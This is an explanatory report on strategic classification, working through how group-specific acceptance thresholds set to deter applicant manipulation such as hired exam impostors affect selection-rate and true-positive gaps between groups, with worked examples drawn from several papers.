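# Does discouraging manipulation narrow the gap between groups? Group-specific thresholds when decision rules are gamed

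## Thresholds, manipulation and gaps between groups

Strategic classification, a field on the border of machine learning and economics, studies decision rules when the people subject to them respond strategically. Banks, employers and colleges commonly give each applicant a score and accept everybody at or above some threshold. Applicants who know roughly what goes into the score have a reason to manipulate it. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who temporarily inflates a reported income. A student might pay someone else to sit an exam. The decision maker can respond by moving the threshold to make such manipulation less rewarding.

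Even if a bank reduces cheating by changing its acceptance thresholds, the gap in acceptance rates between two groups of applicants may not narrow. A threshold applies to honest applicants as well as cheats, so moving it to make faking unprofitable can also exclude or admit many people who never considered faking. The effect on the gap depends on which way each group's threshold moves, and that depends largely on how many members of the group were qualified to begin with.

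### A rule first, then the responses

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with the example of school admission. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

The model is a game with two players, Jury and Contestant, who move in turn. Jury publishes a classifier f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant, who knows f, may then replace the true features x with others, y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant changes features only if f would reject x and some y that f accepts would cost less than 2. (Later papers usually set the value of acceptance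 at 1, so costs can be read as fractions of that value.) Jury's payoff is the probability that the decision on the features presented matches the true label of the original ones. Manipulation therefore lowers Jury's payoff only through the mistakes it causes.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Because Jury commits first, it can work out the reply to each possible rule and choose its rule accordingly. This report calls a decision maker who does this "anticipating" and one who sets thresholds as if scores were fixed "non-anticipating", where the papers say "strategic" and "non-strategic". Hardt and colleagues are skeptical of keeping the rule secret instead, since rules leak and outsiders can often reconstruct them from the decisions.

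Manipulation changes the features a decision maker sees without changing whether the person is qualified, as in the admissions example, where no child learns anything from the unread books. Improvement is effort that can make a person qualified and also raises their features. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, illustrate the difference with an exam, where cheating raises only the score while studying raises both the score and the student's knowledge. Manipulation need not be dishonest, since buying books breaks no rule. The line between manipulation and improvement is also not always clear in practice. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, count preparation courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, as manipulation because the courses drill test-taking tricks, though they grant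 that the courses also teach some of the content.

Classical models assume that qualification is fixed, so they treat every response as manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points this out, then drops the assumption. The assumption still matters here because, as Alhanouti and Naghizadeh observe, most work on gaps between groups allows only for manipulation.

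### Two ways of pricing a fake

A model of manipulation has to say what manipulation costs, and the literature has two main answers.

In the older model, the cost of manipulation depends on how far a person moves. Hu and colleagues set the cost of moving from features x to higher features y at c(y) − c(x), where the cost function c may differ between groups. A person moves only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth, so the people who manipulate are those a short way below the threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small numerical example. Everyone with a score of 50 or more is qualified, and without manipulation a cut-off of 50 would make no mistakes. With manipulation, a cut-off of 52 makes none, because reaching it costs too much for people below 50 but not for people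 just above 50. The decision maker loses nothing, but some qualified people now have to make an extra effort to prove that they are qualified. The natural defence in such a model is to raise the threshold by about as much as people can raise their scores.

A student who hires someone to take an exam pays a more or less fixed fee, whatever the distance between the score the impostor gets and the score the student would have got. The student knows neither score when paying. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) builds its model around this case. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the student's own score never exists, so there is no distance on which to base the fee.

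Manipulation here means swapping one lottery for another. Let F₀(θ) be the share of unqualified people who score below a threshold θ, and F₁(θ) the share of qualified people who do. An unqualified person who plays it straight passes with probability 1 − F₀(θ). One who imitates the qualified passes with probability 1 − F₁(θ). The gain is the difference:

Δ(θ) = F₀(θ) − F₁(θ)

An unqualified person manipulates if their cost, as a fraction of the value of acceptance, is no more than Δ(θ). Costs vary from person to person, and the decision maker knows only their distribution, so it can predict what share of unqualified people will manipulate at each threshold. Qualified people never manipulate, because they would incur a cost to draw from the distribution they already have.

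Suppose unqualified people's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and qualified people's scores follow one with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. At a threshold of 0.5, an unqualified person passes with probability 0.31 honestly and 0.69 through an impostor, a gain of 0.38. At a threshold of 3, the gain falls to about 0.02 because the impostor will probably fail too. At a threshold of −2, it is also about 0.02, because nearly everyone passes unaided. A decision maker can therefore discourage impostors by either raising or lowering the threshold. This differs from the distance model, and much of what follows about groups depends on the difference.

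Actual impostors do seem to sell their services more or less this way. A British court heard that people who took driving tests for others could earn up to £2,000 for a pass, according to The Independent's *The bizarre ways learners are cheating on driving tests as cases spike*. RAC's *DVSA reports 47% rise in driving test cheating across the UK* reports that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the tests, counted 1,084 attempts in twelve months to sit the theory test for someone else. In South Korea, people who sell proxy sittings for TOEIC, an English test, quote a fee for a target score. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"입금만 해주시면 800점 드려요"…토익시험 향한 은밀한 제안*, one seller asked for 6.5 million won in advance for a score in the 800s, and another asked for 4.6 million won for a score in the 900s. The higher score was cheaper, so the fee can hardly have been a charge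 per point. These anecdotes about prices don't show how people respond to a threshold, but they make a fixed cost look like a sensible assumption for exams, though it would be an odd one for the books in the attic.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the impostor model leaves out some possibilities, including that qualified people may also have reason to manipulate and that manipulation may only partly succeed. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, manipulation has a fixed cost and adds a random boost to the person's own score. The starting score therefore matters again, and a qualified applicant with an unluckily low score may well cheat. Xie and colleagues still treat manipulation as imitation, but in their model the decision maker catches some cheats and unqualified people can choose to improve instead.

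### Base rates and two kinds of gap

A group's base rate, written α, is the share of its members who are qualified before anyone responds to the rule. Whether a base rate counts as high or low depends on what mistakes cost. Say the decision maker gains u₊ from each qualified person it accepts and loses u₋ on each unqualified one. Accepting the whole group brings in, per head,

αu₊ − (1 − α)u₋

which is zero when α = u₋/(u₊ + u₋). This is the break-even base rate. If the gain and the loss are equal it is one half. For a lender who loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it is two thirds. Zhang and colleagues call groups above the line "majority-qualified" and groups below it "majority-unqualified", which can mislead: to that lender, a group in which 60 per cent would repay is "majority-unqualified".

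The selection-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of members the decision maker accepts. A rule with no such gap satisfies demographic parity. The true-positive gap is the difference in the share of each group's *qualified* members accepted. If it is zero, the rule satisfies equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

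The two gaps can disagree even when nobody manipulates and the same threshold applies to all. Keep the normal distributions from above, with a threshold of 0.5, and take two groups that differ only in their base rates: 0.7 in Group A and 0.3 in Group B. Qualified people pass with probability 0.69 whichever group they belong to, so the true-positive gap is zero. The selection rates are another matter:

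Group A: 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.58

Group B: 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 0.31 ≈ 0.42

The selection-rate gap of about 0.15 is the difference in base rates (0.4) times the difference between the pass rates of qualified and unqualified people (0.38). A better test therefore widens the gap. A perfect test, which passes all qualified people and nobody else, would widen it to 0.4.

Hardt, Price and Srebro reject demographic parity because it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They add that it lets a decision maker accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match, and that this can happen naturally when there is little or no data on the second group. Equal opportunity allows a perfect predictor, but it takes the label "qualified" as given. If Group B has fewer qualified members because of past exclusion, a policy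 can have a true-positive gap of zero and still leave the effects of that exclusion in place. The choice between the measures is partly a moral one, and anyone who reports that a policy "promotes fairness" has to name the gap it closes.

### Why use a separate threshold for each group?

One reason is self-interest. In the example, qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to score 0.5, so that score carries no information about whether someone is qualified. The best estimate is then the group's base rate, which is 70 per cent in Group A and 30 per cent in Group B. A decision maker who weighs both kinds of error equally, and who may look at group membership, would accept a person with this score from Group A and reject one from Group B. In general, the best threshold for a non-anticipating decision maker is the score at which the density of qualified people, divided by the density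 of unqualified people, equals u₋(1 − α)/(u₊α), so the threshold rises as the base rate falls.

Separate thresholds can also promote equality. Where the scores of qualified people differ between groups, a shared threshold accepts different shares of them. Hardt, Price and Srebro show that two suitably chosen thresholds can always equalize these shares, the true-positive rates, if the scores vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues similarly allow group-specific thresholds in their model because exact equality may be impossible without them. The table shows how much these purposes differ in the running example before any manipulation.

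| Rule | Threshold, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | True-positive rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| B's threshold lowered until selection rates match | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.82 |
| Fewest errors in each group | −0.35 / 1.35 | 0.83 / 0.17 | 0.91 / 0.36 |

Lowering Group B's threshold closes the selection-rate gap but opens a true-positive gap of 0.13 in B's favour. Minimising errors separately for each group produces much larger gaps, 0.66 in selection rate and 0.55 in true-positive rate. This second rule is the usual starting point in the models. It describes a decision maker who uses separate thresholds, ignores manipulation and has no duty to equalise anything between groups. The disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate under this rule, which here is Group B on either measure.

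Manipulation is another reason to use group-specific thresholds, since members of one group may be able to game the rule more easily than members of another, and a threshold that deters one group may do little to deter the other. It is doubtful that the law lets a decision maker act on any of these reasons when the groups are races or sexes, which is why Hu and colleagues assume one rule for all groups.

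### Whose scores count?

Once people manipulate, a group has two score distributions, the original one and the one the decision maker sees. Zhang and colleagues measure both gaps on the original scores, as do Xie and colleagues. Their selection rate is the share of a group that would clear the threshold if nobody had responded to it. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, instead measure the gap after manipulation, as do Lv and colleagues. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) describes measuring after manipulation as the typical practice.

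Measuring the gap before or after manipulation can lead to different conclusions. If half of the unqualified people in each group hire impostors under the single threshold of 0.5, the pass rate of the unqualified rises from 0.31 to 0.50. Group B gains more because it has more unqualified members. Selection rates become 0.63 for A and 0.56 for B, and the gap falls from 0.15 to 0.08. If the bank then stops the impostors without changing the threshold, the gap measured after manipulation returns to 0.15. By that measure, stopping fraud has made the groups less equal, although every honest applicant has the same chance as before. Measured on original scores, the gap stays at 0.15 throughout.

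Measuring the gap on the original scores therefore isolates the effect of the thresholds and does not count more successful cheating as greater equality. But nobody observes those scores, so a regulator who examines the bank's records will find the gap that includes the impostors. The true-positive gap avoids this problem in the impostor model, where qualified people never manipulate, but not in models where they do.

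## How base rates decide which way thresholds move

Raising and lowering the threshold both discourage impostors, but they have opposite effects on honest members. Zhang and colleagues find that a decision maker who anticipates manipulation raises the threshold for a group whose base rate is below break-even and lowers it for a group whose base rate is above. When two groups lie on opposite sides of break-even, their thresholds therefore move apart.

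### What impostors cost the decision maker

In the impostor model, an unqualified person manipulates if their cost is no more than the benefit Δ(θ). Write F_C for the distribution of costs in a group, so that F_C(z) is the share of members whose cost is z or less. The probability that an unqualified member manipulates is then

p(θ) = F_C(Δ(θ))

If costs are uniform on [0, 1], so that every cost between zero and the full value of acceptance is equally common, then p(θ) = Δ(θ).

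As the threshold rises from a very low level, Δ grows for as long as each step cuts off a larger share of unqualified people than of qualified ones. It stops growing where the two score densities cross. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher score always makes a person more likely to be qualified, so the densities cross only once and p(θ) has a single peak. The threshold where they cross is the manipulation peak. In the running example it is 0.5, and with costs uniform on [0, 1] about 38 per cent of unqualified people would hire an impostor there. The position of the peak depends only on the score distributions. Cheaper impostors make the peak higher without moving it, and the base rate affects neither its height nor its position.

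Some clients of impostors would have passed anyway, so each impostor adds only Δ(θ) wrong acceptances on average. A share 1 − α of the group is unqualified, a share p(θ) of those people manipulate, and each wrong acceptance costs u₋. The loss per head is therefore

Ψ = u₋(1 − α) · Δ(θ) · F_C(Δ(θ))

and the payoff of an anticipating decision maker is

U(θ) = u₊α[1 − F₁(θ)] − u₋(1 − α)[1 − F₀(θ)] − Ψ

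A non-anticipating decision maker maximises the same expression without Ψ. The benefit Δ enters the loss twice, because a threshold that lowers Δ reduces both the number of impostors and the share of them who succeed. With costs uniform on [0, 1], a threshold that halves Δ cuts the loss by three quarters.

### Away from the peak

A score at the peak carries no information about qualification, so a person with that score is worth accepting only if the group is above break-even. Even a decision maker who ignores manipulation therefore sets the threshold above the peak for a group below break-even, and below the peak for a group above break-even.

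Suppose the decision maker now takes impostors into account. Moving the threshold slightly from its old value causes almost no loss on honest applicants, because accepting those right at the threshold brings as much gain as loss on average. But a small step away from the peak immediately reduces the loss from impostors. The first step is therefore always worthwhile, and the decision maker keeps moving the threshold until the loss from misjudging more honest applicants would equal the loss avoided by deterring more impostors.

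The size of the move comes from the condition that Zhang and colleagues derive for the best threshold. Let m be the marginal loss, the rate at which Ψ grows as Δ grows. At the best threshold, the density of qualified people divided by the density of unqualified people equals

[u₋(1 − α) − m] / [u₊α − m]

With no manipulation, m is zero and this is the ordinary rule for a decision maker who does not anticipate manipulation. Subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction moves it further from 1, provided both stay positive. In a group below break-even, the fraction starts above 1, so it grows and the threshold rises. In a group above break-even, it starts below 1, so it shrinks and the threshold falls.

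This doesn't yet explain why the decision maker never jumps over the peak to deter impostors from the other side. The proof uses a rearrangement of the payoff. Since F₀ = F₁ + Δ,

U(θ) = constant + u₋(1 − α) · Δ(θ)[1 − F_C(Δ(θ))] + [u₋(1 − α) − u₊α] · F₁(θ)

Two thresholds on opposite sides of the peak that give the same Δ attract equally many impostors and have the same middle term, so only the last term differs. F₁ is larger at the higher threshold, and its coefficient is positive below break-even and negative above it. Below break-even, then, any threshold to the left of the peak gives a lower payoff than the one to the right that deters impostors equally well. Above break-even, the reverse holds.

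Zhang and colleagues combine these results in Theorem 5.3. Below break-even, the anticipating threshold lies above the non-anticipating one, which lies above the peak. Above break-even, the order is reversed. In both cases the anticipating threshold is further from the peak, so a smaller share of unqualified people manipulate.

The exception is a group exactly at break-even, where the non-anticipating threshold is at the peak. The anticipating decision maker leaves it there if manipulation is difficult enough, but if manipulation is easy, moves it to one of two equally profitable thresholds, one strict and one lax. Easy manipulation can also give the payoff several local maxima in groups away from break-even, so a search that makes small adjustments to a threshold may stop at a maximum that isn't the highest.

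The theorem assumes that the marginal loss does not fall as the benefit of manipulation grows. Uniformly distributed costs satisfy this assumption as long as the benefit never exceeds the highest cost in the group. Zhang and colleagues also check beta distributions, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, and find the assumption mild unless the test separates qualified and unqualified people very sharply. A more demanding assumption is that the decision maker knows the distribution of costs in each group. Zhang and colleagues had no real data on manipulation costs and chose distributions for their calculations.

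### Two groups on opposite sides of break-even

In the running example, Groups A and B have base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and both kinds of error have equal weight. Here, costs are uniform on [0, 1] in both groups, so the groups still differ only in their base rates.

With these costs the marginal loss m is 2(1 − α)Δ, and the ratio of densities at a threshold θ is e^(θ − 0.5). For Group B the anticipating threshold therefore solves

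e^(θ − 0.5) = (0.7 − 1.4Δ(θ)) / (0.3 − 1.4Δ(θ))

The solution is about 2.01, where Δ is 0.13 and the right-hand side has risen from 2.3 to about 4.5. For Group A, the corresponding fraction falls from 0.43 to 0.31 and the threshold falls from −0.35 to −0.68. The table shows the results for each group (gaps quoted in the text come from unrounded figures).

| | Ignoring manipulation, A / B | Anticipating manipulation, A / B |
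|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.35 / 1.35 | −0.68 / 2.01 |
| Share of unqualified people who manipulate | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| Selection rate on original scores | 0.83 / 0.17 | 0.89 / 0.06 |
| Selection rate counting successful manipulators | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.90 / 0.07 |
| True-positive rate | 0.91 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.16 |
| Payoff per head | 0.424 / −0.006 | 0.430 / 0.019 |

The policy reduces manipulation in both groups, by more than half in Group B, but it also makes the groups less equal. The selection-rate gap grows from 0.66 to 0.83, and the true-positive-rate gap grows from 0.55 to 0.80.

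Most of the harm falls on the qualified members of Group B, who number 300 out of 1,000. The non-anticipating decision maker accepts 109 of them and the anticipating one accepts 47. None of the 62 who lose their places had a reason to hire an impostor. In return, the number of unqualified people the decision maker accepts from Group B drops from 115 to 28, counting those who get in through impostors.

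In Group A, by contrast, the anticipating decision maker accepts more unqualified people than before, 237 per 1,000 members instead of 213. Fewer of them are successful impostors, but the lower threshold lets in more honest but unqualified people. Discouraging manipulation therefore does not always reduce wrong acceptances. The decision maker tolerates the increase because the lower threshold also brings in 29 more qualified people.

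The decision maker has the strongest commercial reason to anticipate manipulation in Group B, the group this policy hurts. Allowing for manipulation raises the payoff from Group A by little more than 1 per cent, but in Group B it turns a small loss into a profit. A decision maker who kept ignoring impostors in Group B would do slightly better to reject the whole group.

The gap grows more if it includes people accepted through manipulation, as it does in Lv and colleagues' measure. Before the thresholds move, counting these people narrows the gap from 0.66 to about 0.63. After the move, successful manipulators add about 1 percentage point to each group's selection rate, and the gap is 0.83 on either measure. The gap therefore grows by 0.20 when they are counted, instead of 0.17. Anticipating manipulation moves the thresholds apart and also removes the extra acceptances that Group B had gained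 through it.

Theorem 5.4 gives the general result for two groups on opposite sides of break-even. If the group below break-even is disadvantaged under the non-anticipating thresholds, both the selection-rate gap and the true-positive gap widen, and that group stays disadvantaged. This follows because, by Theorem 5.3, the advantaged group's threshold falls and the disadvantaged group's threshold rises, which moves the rates further apart. Costs affect how far each threshold moves but not its direction. Zhang and colleagues also drew 40 random pairs of base rates on opposite sides of break-even, with normal scores and beta-distributed costs, and the gap widened in every pair. Because the simulated people behave as the model assumes, this is a check on the algebra.

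The condition that the group below break-even is also the disadvantaged one usually holds, but it does not follow from the base rates alone. Suppose the test separated the members of Group B much better than those of Group A, so that B's qualified members had a mean score of 4 instead of 1. A non-anticipating decision maker would then accept 96 per cent of B's qualified members and 91 per cent of A's. Lowering A's threshold and raising B's would first close that true-positive gap and then open one in the other direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues gave conditions that rule such cases out. Equal score distributions are enough for both measures. For the selection-rate gap, the distributions can differ in any way if one base rate is high enough or the other low enough.

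Theorem 5.4 can matter even when groups differ only slightly. Suppose the base rates are 0.51 and 0.49, and manipulation costs are lower, uniform on [0, 0.5] in both groups. A non-anticipating decision maker sets thresholds of 0.46 and 0.54 and accepts 52 and 48 per cent. At thresholds like these, roughly three quarters of unqualified people would hire an impostor, so an anticipating decision maker moves its thresholds far from the peak, to −0.49 and 1.53, and accepts 81 and 18 per cent. A difference of two percentage points in base rates thus produces a gap of 63 percentage points in acceptance rates. A small error in estimating a base rate could have the same effect if it put a group on the wrong side of break-even.

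Changing the losses from errors also moves the break-even base rate, which can put a group on the other side of it. In the credit-score calculations of Zhang and colleagues, the gap between Hispanic and African-American borrowers widens when a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, but can narrow when it costs twice as much.

### Two groups on the same side

When both groups are below break-even, both thresholds rise. Whether the gap narrows then depends on which group loses more of its acceptances, and that depends heavily on how easy manipulation is in each group. The easier it is, the larger the marginal loss at any given threshold, and the further the decision maker has to raise the threshold to avoid that loss.

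Theorem 5.5 uses this to show that the gap can close. If manipulation costs fall in the advantaged group while the disadvantaged group is held fixed, the advantaged group's threshold rises, and low enough costs can make its selection rate or true-positive rate arbitrarily low. At some point the gap is smaller than it was under the non-anticipating thresholds, and if costs fall far enough, the advantaged group becomes the disadvantaged one. So for any disadvantaged group, there are costs in the other group that would narrow the gap, but the theorem doesn't imply that real costs are like that.

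In one example, Group A's base rate changes to 0.4 while Group B's stays at 0.3. Group B's costs remain uniform on [0, 1], but impostors are cheaper in Group A, with costs uniform on [0, 0.5], perhaps because its members have more money or know whom to ask. The thresholds rise from 0.91 to 1.97 for Group A and from 1.35 to 2.01 for Group B. The share of unqualified people who manipulate falls from 0.71 to 0.28 in Group A and from 0.28 to 0.13 in Group B. The selection-rate gap also shrinks, from 0.15 to 0.02, so discouraging manipulation and narrowing the gap are compatible aims in this example.

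Selection rates fall sharply in both groups, from 32 to 8 per cent in Group A and from 17 to 6 per cent in Group B. Out of 1,000 members of each group, the decision maker used to accept 215 qualified people from A and 109 from B, and now accepts 66 and 47. The gap has closed because the decision maker turns nearly everyone away, and Group B, the disadvantaged group, now gets in fewer than half as many qualified members as before. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, citing work by Estornell and colleagues, distinguish two ways to narrow a gap. "Inclusiveness" means accepting more of the disadvantaged group, and "selectivity" means accepting fewer of the advantaged one. This example is harsher than selectivity because the disadvantaged group loses places too.

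Measuring the gap after manipulation makes the improvement look larger. Impostors who could easily game the rule had lifted Group A's selection rate to 48 per cent and Group B's to 22 per cent, a gap of 0.25, and the new thresholds reduce it to 0.03. Part of Group A's original advantage had come from cheating, and few people would regret its loss. But the new thresholds also exclude most of Group A's honest qualified members.

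The next table keeps Group B's costs as they are and varies those of Group A.

| Decision maker and A's costs | Threshold, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | Gap | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 0.91 / 1.35 | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.15 | 53% |
| Anticipates; costs too high for anyone in A to manipulate | 0.91 / 2.01 | 0.32 / 0.06 | 0.26 | 19% |
| Anticipates; costs uniform on [0, 1], as in B | 1.51 / 2.01 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.10 | 39% |
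| Anticipates; costs uniform on [0, 0.5] | 1.97 / 2.01 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.02 | 77% |

If nobody in Group A can afford an impostor, the decision maker has no reason to move A's threshold, and only Group B bears the burden. The gap then widens, even though both groups are below break-even. With equal costs, the gap narrows from 0.15 to 0.10, but Group B's selection rate drops from 53 to 39 per cent of Group A's. The difference shrinks mainly because both rates are now small. Measured by the ratio of selection rates, inequality has increased, so in this case even the direction of the effect depends on whether the groups are compared by difference or by ratio.

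Lowering manipulation costs further in Group A eventually reverses both gaps, but the true-positive gap reverses first. When A's costs run up to about 0.47, both groups face the same threshold. The true-positive gap is then zero, but a selection-rate gap of 0.013 remains because A has more qualified members. When A's costs run up to about 0.39, the selection rates are equal, but a qualified member of Group A is slightly less likely to be selected than a qualified member of Group B. When they run up to 0.3, A is disadvantaged on both measures. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when groups have equal score distributions, there is always some distribution of costs in the advantaged group that makes the thresholds equal, which removes the true-positive gap entirely and shrinks the selection-rate gap.

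Theorems 5.4 and 5.5 do not cover pairs of groups that are both above break-even, but Theorem 5.3 still applies, and both thresholds fall. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.6 and costs uniform on [0, 1], selection rates rise from 83 and 68 per cent to 89 and 78 per cent, and the gap narrows from 0.15 to 0.11. Lower manipulation costs in the disadvantaged group, B, now help equality. If B's costs run only up to 0.5, the decision maker lowers B's threshold further and accepts 88 per cent of the group, and the gap almost disappears. This is a much more attractive way to narrow a gap, at least for applicants, because more people are accepted from both groups. But it requires most people in both groups to be worth accepting, which is seldom true in competitive admissions and hiring. The model also has no limit on places, and a college with a fixed number could not lower both thresholds.

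### When applicants start from their own scores

In the impostor model, a lower threshold can deter manipulation. But where people know their own scores, lowering the threshold lets those who were just short of it pass and leaves others just short of the new one.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model applicants who add a random boost to their own scores, and their result differs from Theorem 5.3. In their Proposition 8, the anticipating decision maker sets a *higher* threshold than the non-anticipating one, whatever the base rate. Fewer unqualified people and more qualified people then get in through manipulation. This benefits the decision maker, because a qualified person who has inflated their score is still qualified. A higher threshold does less harm here than in the impostor model, where the decision maker loses the qualified people who miss the threshold.

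The proposition relies on many conditions, including symmetric score distributions that overlap only in part. But Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that the threshold moves in the same direction in calculations that relax some of these conditions. They took score distributions from American credit data, made improvement too difficult for anyone to choose, and varied the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9. The anticipating threshold was higher at every base rate. At base rates of 0.75 and above, however, the anticipating decision maker faced slightly more manipulation by unqualified people than the non-anticipating one did, because the non-anticipating threshold was so low that many unqualified people passed without manipulating.

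Theorem 5.4 therefore doesn't hold in this model. If both thresholds rise, a group above break-even also loses acceptances, and the gap can widen or narrow even when the base rates are on opposite sides of it. Applying the base-rate rule to an actual policy would require knowing whether people manipulate more like a student who sends someone else to the exam or a borrower who adds a few points to a known score.

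## Changing what the decision maker values

In the impostor model, an unqualified applicant cannot become qualified. Xie and colleagues let an unqualified student either hire an impostor or study to become qualified. A college may then want its threshold to encourage study as well as deter cheating, and it can weight the two aims separately. Their Theorem 4.6 gives conditions under which changing the weights can "always" reduce manipulation and narrow the gap between two groups. However, two groups that differ only in their base rates can fall into the one case that the theorem leaves out.

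### Cheating or studying

A student who hires an impostor still draws a score from the distribution of qualified people, but the college now detects the cheating with probability ε and rejects the student. A student who studies becomes qualified with probability q and then draws a score from that distribution. If studying fails, the student stays unqualified but tends to score somewhat better than before. F_I(θ) is the share of these failed improvers who score below θ. As in the impostor model, only unqualified people act.

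The chance of acceptance is (1 − ε)[1 − F₁(θ)] for someone who manipulates and q[1 − F₁(θ)] + (1 − q)[1 − F_I(θ)] for someone who tries to improve. The advantage of manipulating is the difference:

G(θ) = (1 − q − ε)[1 − F₁(θ)] − (1 − q)[1 − F_I(θ)]

Each person has a cost of manipulating, C_M, and a cost of improving, C_I. A person manipulates if C_M − C_I is no more than G(θ), and p(θ) is the share of unqualified people for whom this is true.

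At a very low threshold everybody passes except the cheats the college catches, so G is −ε. At a very high threshold nobody passes, so G is zero. If q + ε is at least 1, manipulating never gives a better chance of passing than improving, but its disadvantage shrinks steadily as the threshold rises, so manipulation keeps increasing. If q + ε is less than 1, G rises above zero and then falls back, so manipulation peaks at the threshold where the density of qualified people divided by the density of failed improvers equals (1 − q)/(1 − q − ε). This threshold rises with q and ε but, as before, does not depend on the base rate or the costs.

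Xie and colleagues' numerical examples use the same score distributions as the running example. Failed improvers have a mean score of 0.5, halfway between the means for unqualified and qualified people, and the cost difference C_M − C_I is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. When q and ε are both 0.5, the share of unqualified people who manipulate rises from 2 per cent at the lowest thresholds towards 50 per cent at the highest. When both are 0.2, the share rises from 21 per cent to a peak of 59 per cent at a threshold of 1.33, then falls towards 50 per cent.

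That 50 per cent is a little odd, because it means that half of the unqualified students would still pay an impostor to sit an exam that nobody can pass. This happens because Xie and colleagues assume that every unqualified person who stays in the system either manipulates or improves, so nobody can choose to do neither. In the impostor model, a high enough threshold reduces manipulation to zero. In Xie and colleagues' model, a strict threshold can only reduce it to the share of people for whom cheating costs no more than studying, while a lax one can reduce it further.

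### Three parts of the payoff

The decision maker gains u from each qualified person it accepts and loses u from each unqualified one, so the break-even base rate is one half throughout. Xie and colleagues split the difference between the anticipating and the non-anticipating payoff into three parts:

U(θ) = Û(θ) + u(1 − α)(φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃)

φ₁ = (1 − p) · q · [(1 − F₀) + (1 − F₁)]

φ₂ = (1 − p) · (1 − q) · (F₀ − F_I)

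φ₃ = p · [(1 − ε)(1 − F₁) − (1 − F₀)]

Here Û is the payoff if nobody responds. The gain from successful improvement is φ₁, which contains two pass rates because each success replaces an unqualified applicant the college might accept with a qualified one. The loss from failed improvement is φ₂, since these people are still unqualified but more of them pass. The loss from manipulation is φ₃, which is the same loss from impostors as before when ε is zero.

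A decision maker with adjusted preferences maximises

Û(θ) + k₁φ₁ − k₂φ₂ − k₃φ₃

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the preference weights. Setting all three to u(1 − α) gives back the ordinary anticipating decision maker, and setting all three to zero gives the non-anticipating one. Changing the weights changes which threshold the decision maker picks, but what it earns at that threshold is still U(θ). A college that doubles k₁ is choosing to act as if each student who studies successfully were worth more than they are to it, and any loss that results is real.

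Theorem 4.6 uses only k₁ and k₂, although raising k₃ is the obvious way to discourage manipulation. A larger k₃ can raise or lower the threshold, and Xie and colleagues establish the direction only for cases where ε is high enough, in which the threshold falls. The direction varies partly because φ₃ can be negative. At a low threshold, most unqualified people would pass honestly, so the college benefits when some of them hire impostors and get caught.

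### Which way the threshold moves

Raising k₁, the weight on successful improvement, lowers the threshold because the decision maker then looks for a threshold at which φ₁ is higher. φ₁ is highest when the college accepts everybody, because manipulation is then at its lowest and every successful improver gets in. The proof covers only the limit in which k₁ grows so large that nothing else counts. A smaller increase is guaranteed to lower the threshold only if φ₁ falls steadily as the threshold rises. It does in Xie and colleagues' numerical examples, but might not if costs were bunched closely together.

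Improvement can lower the threshold even without a change of weights. Xie and colleagues prove that the anticipating threshold is below the non-anticipating one, whatever the base rate, if studying succeeds often enough and there is some threshold at which at least half of unqualified people would study. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, with q and ε both 0.5, the threshold falls from 1.89 to about −0.5, and the share of qualified people who get in rises from 19 to 93 per cent. In the impostor model, by contrast, a group below break-even always faces a higher threshold.

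Raising k₂ is supposed to do the opposite, raising the threshold, when the base rate is one half or less. If everybody passes or nobody does, failed improvers gain nothing from their better scores, so the loss from failed improvement disappears. A decision maker who cares very strongly about φ₂ will therefore accept everybody or nobody. Û is zero if nobody is accepted and u(2α − 1) if everybody is. The second value is negative if most of the group is unqualified, so according to the proof the decision maker prefers to reject everybody.

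But this comparison leaves out φ₁ and φ₃, which still count at their usual weights. In the group with a base rate of 0.2, if the college accepts everyone except the cheats it catches, nearly all of the unqualified students study and half of those succeed. The college then gains 0.19u per person, compared with nothing if it rejects everyone. A larger k₂ therefore lowers the threshold, even though the base rate is far below one half. The result also requires that accepting everybody would produce a net loss after people have responded. This condition holds in the example that Xie and colleagues use to illustrate a larger k₂.

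### Four combinations

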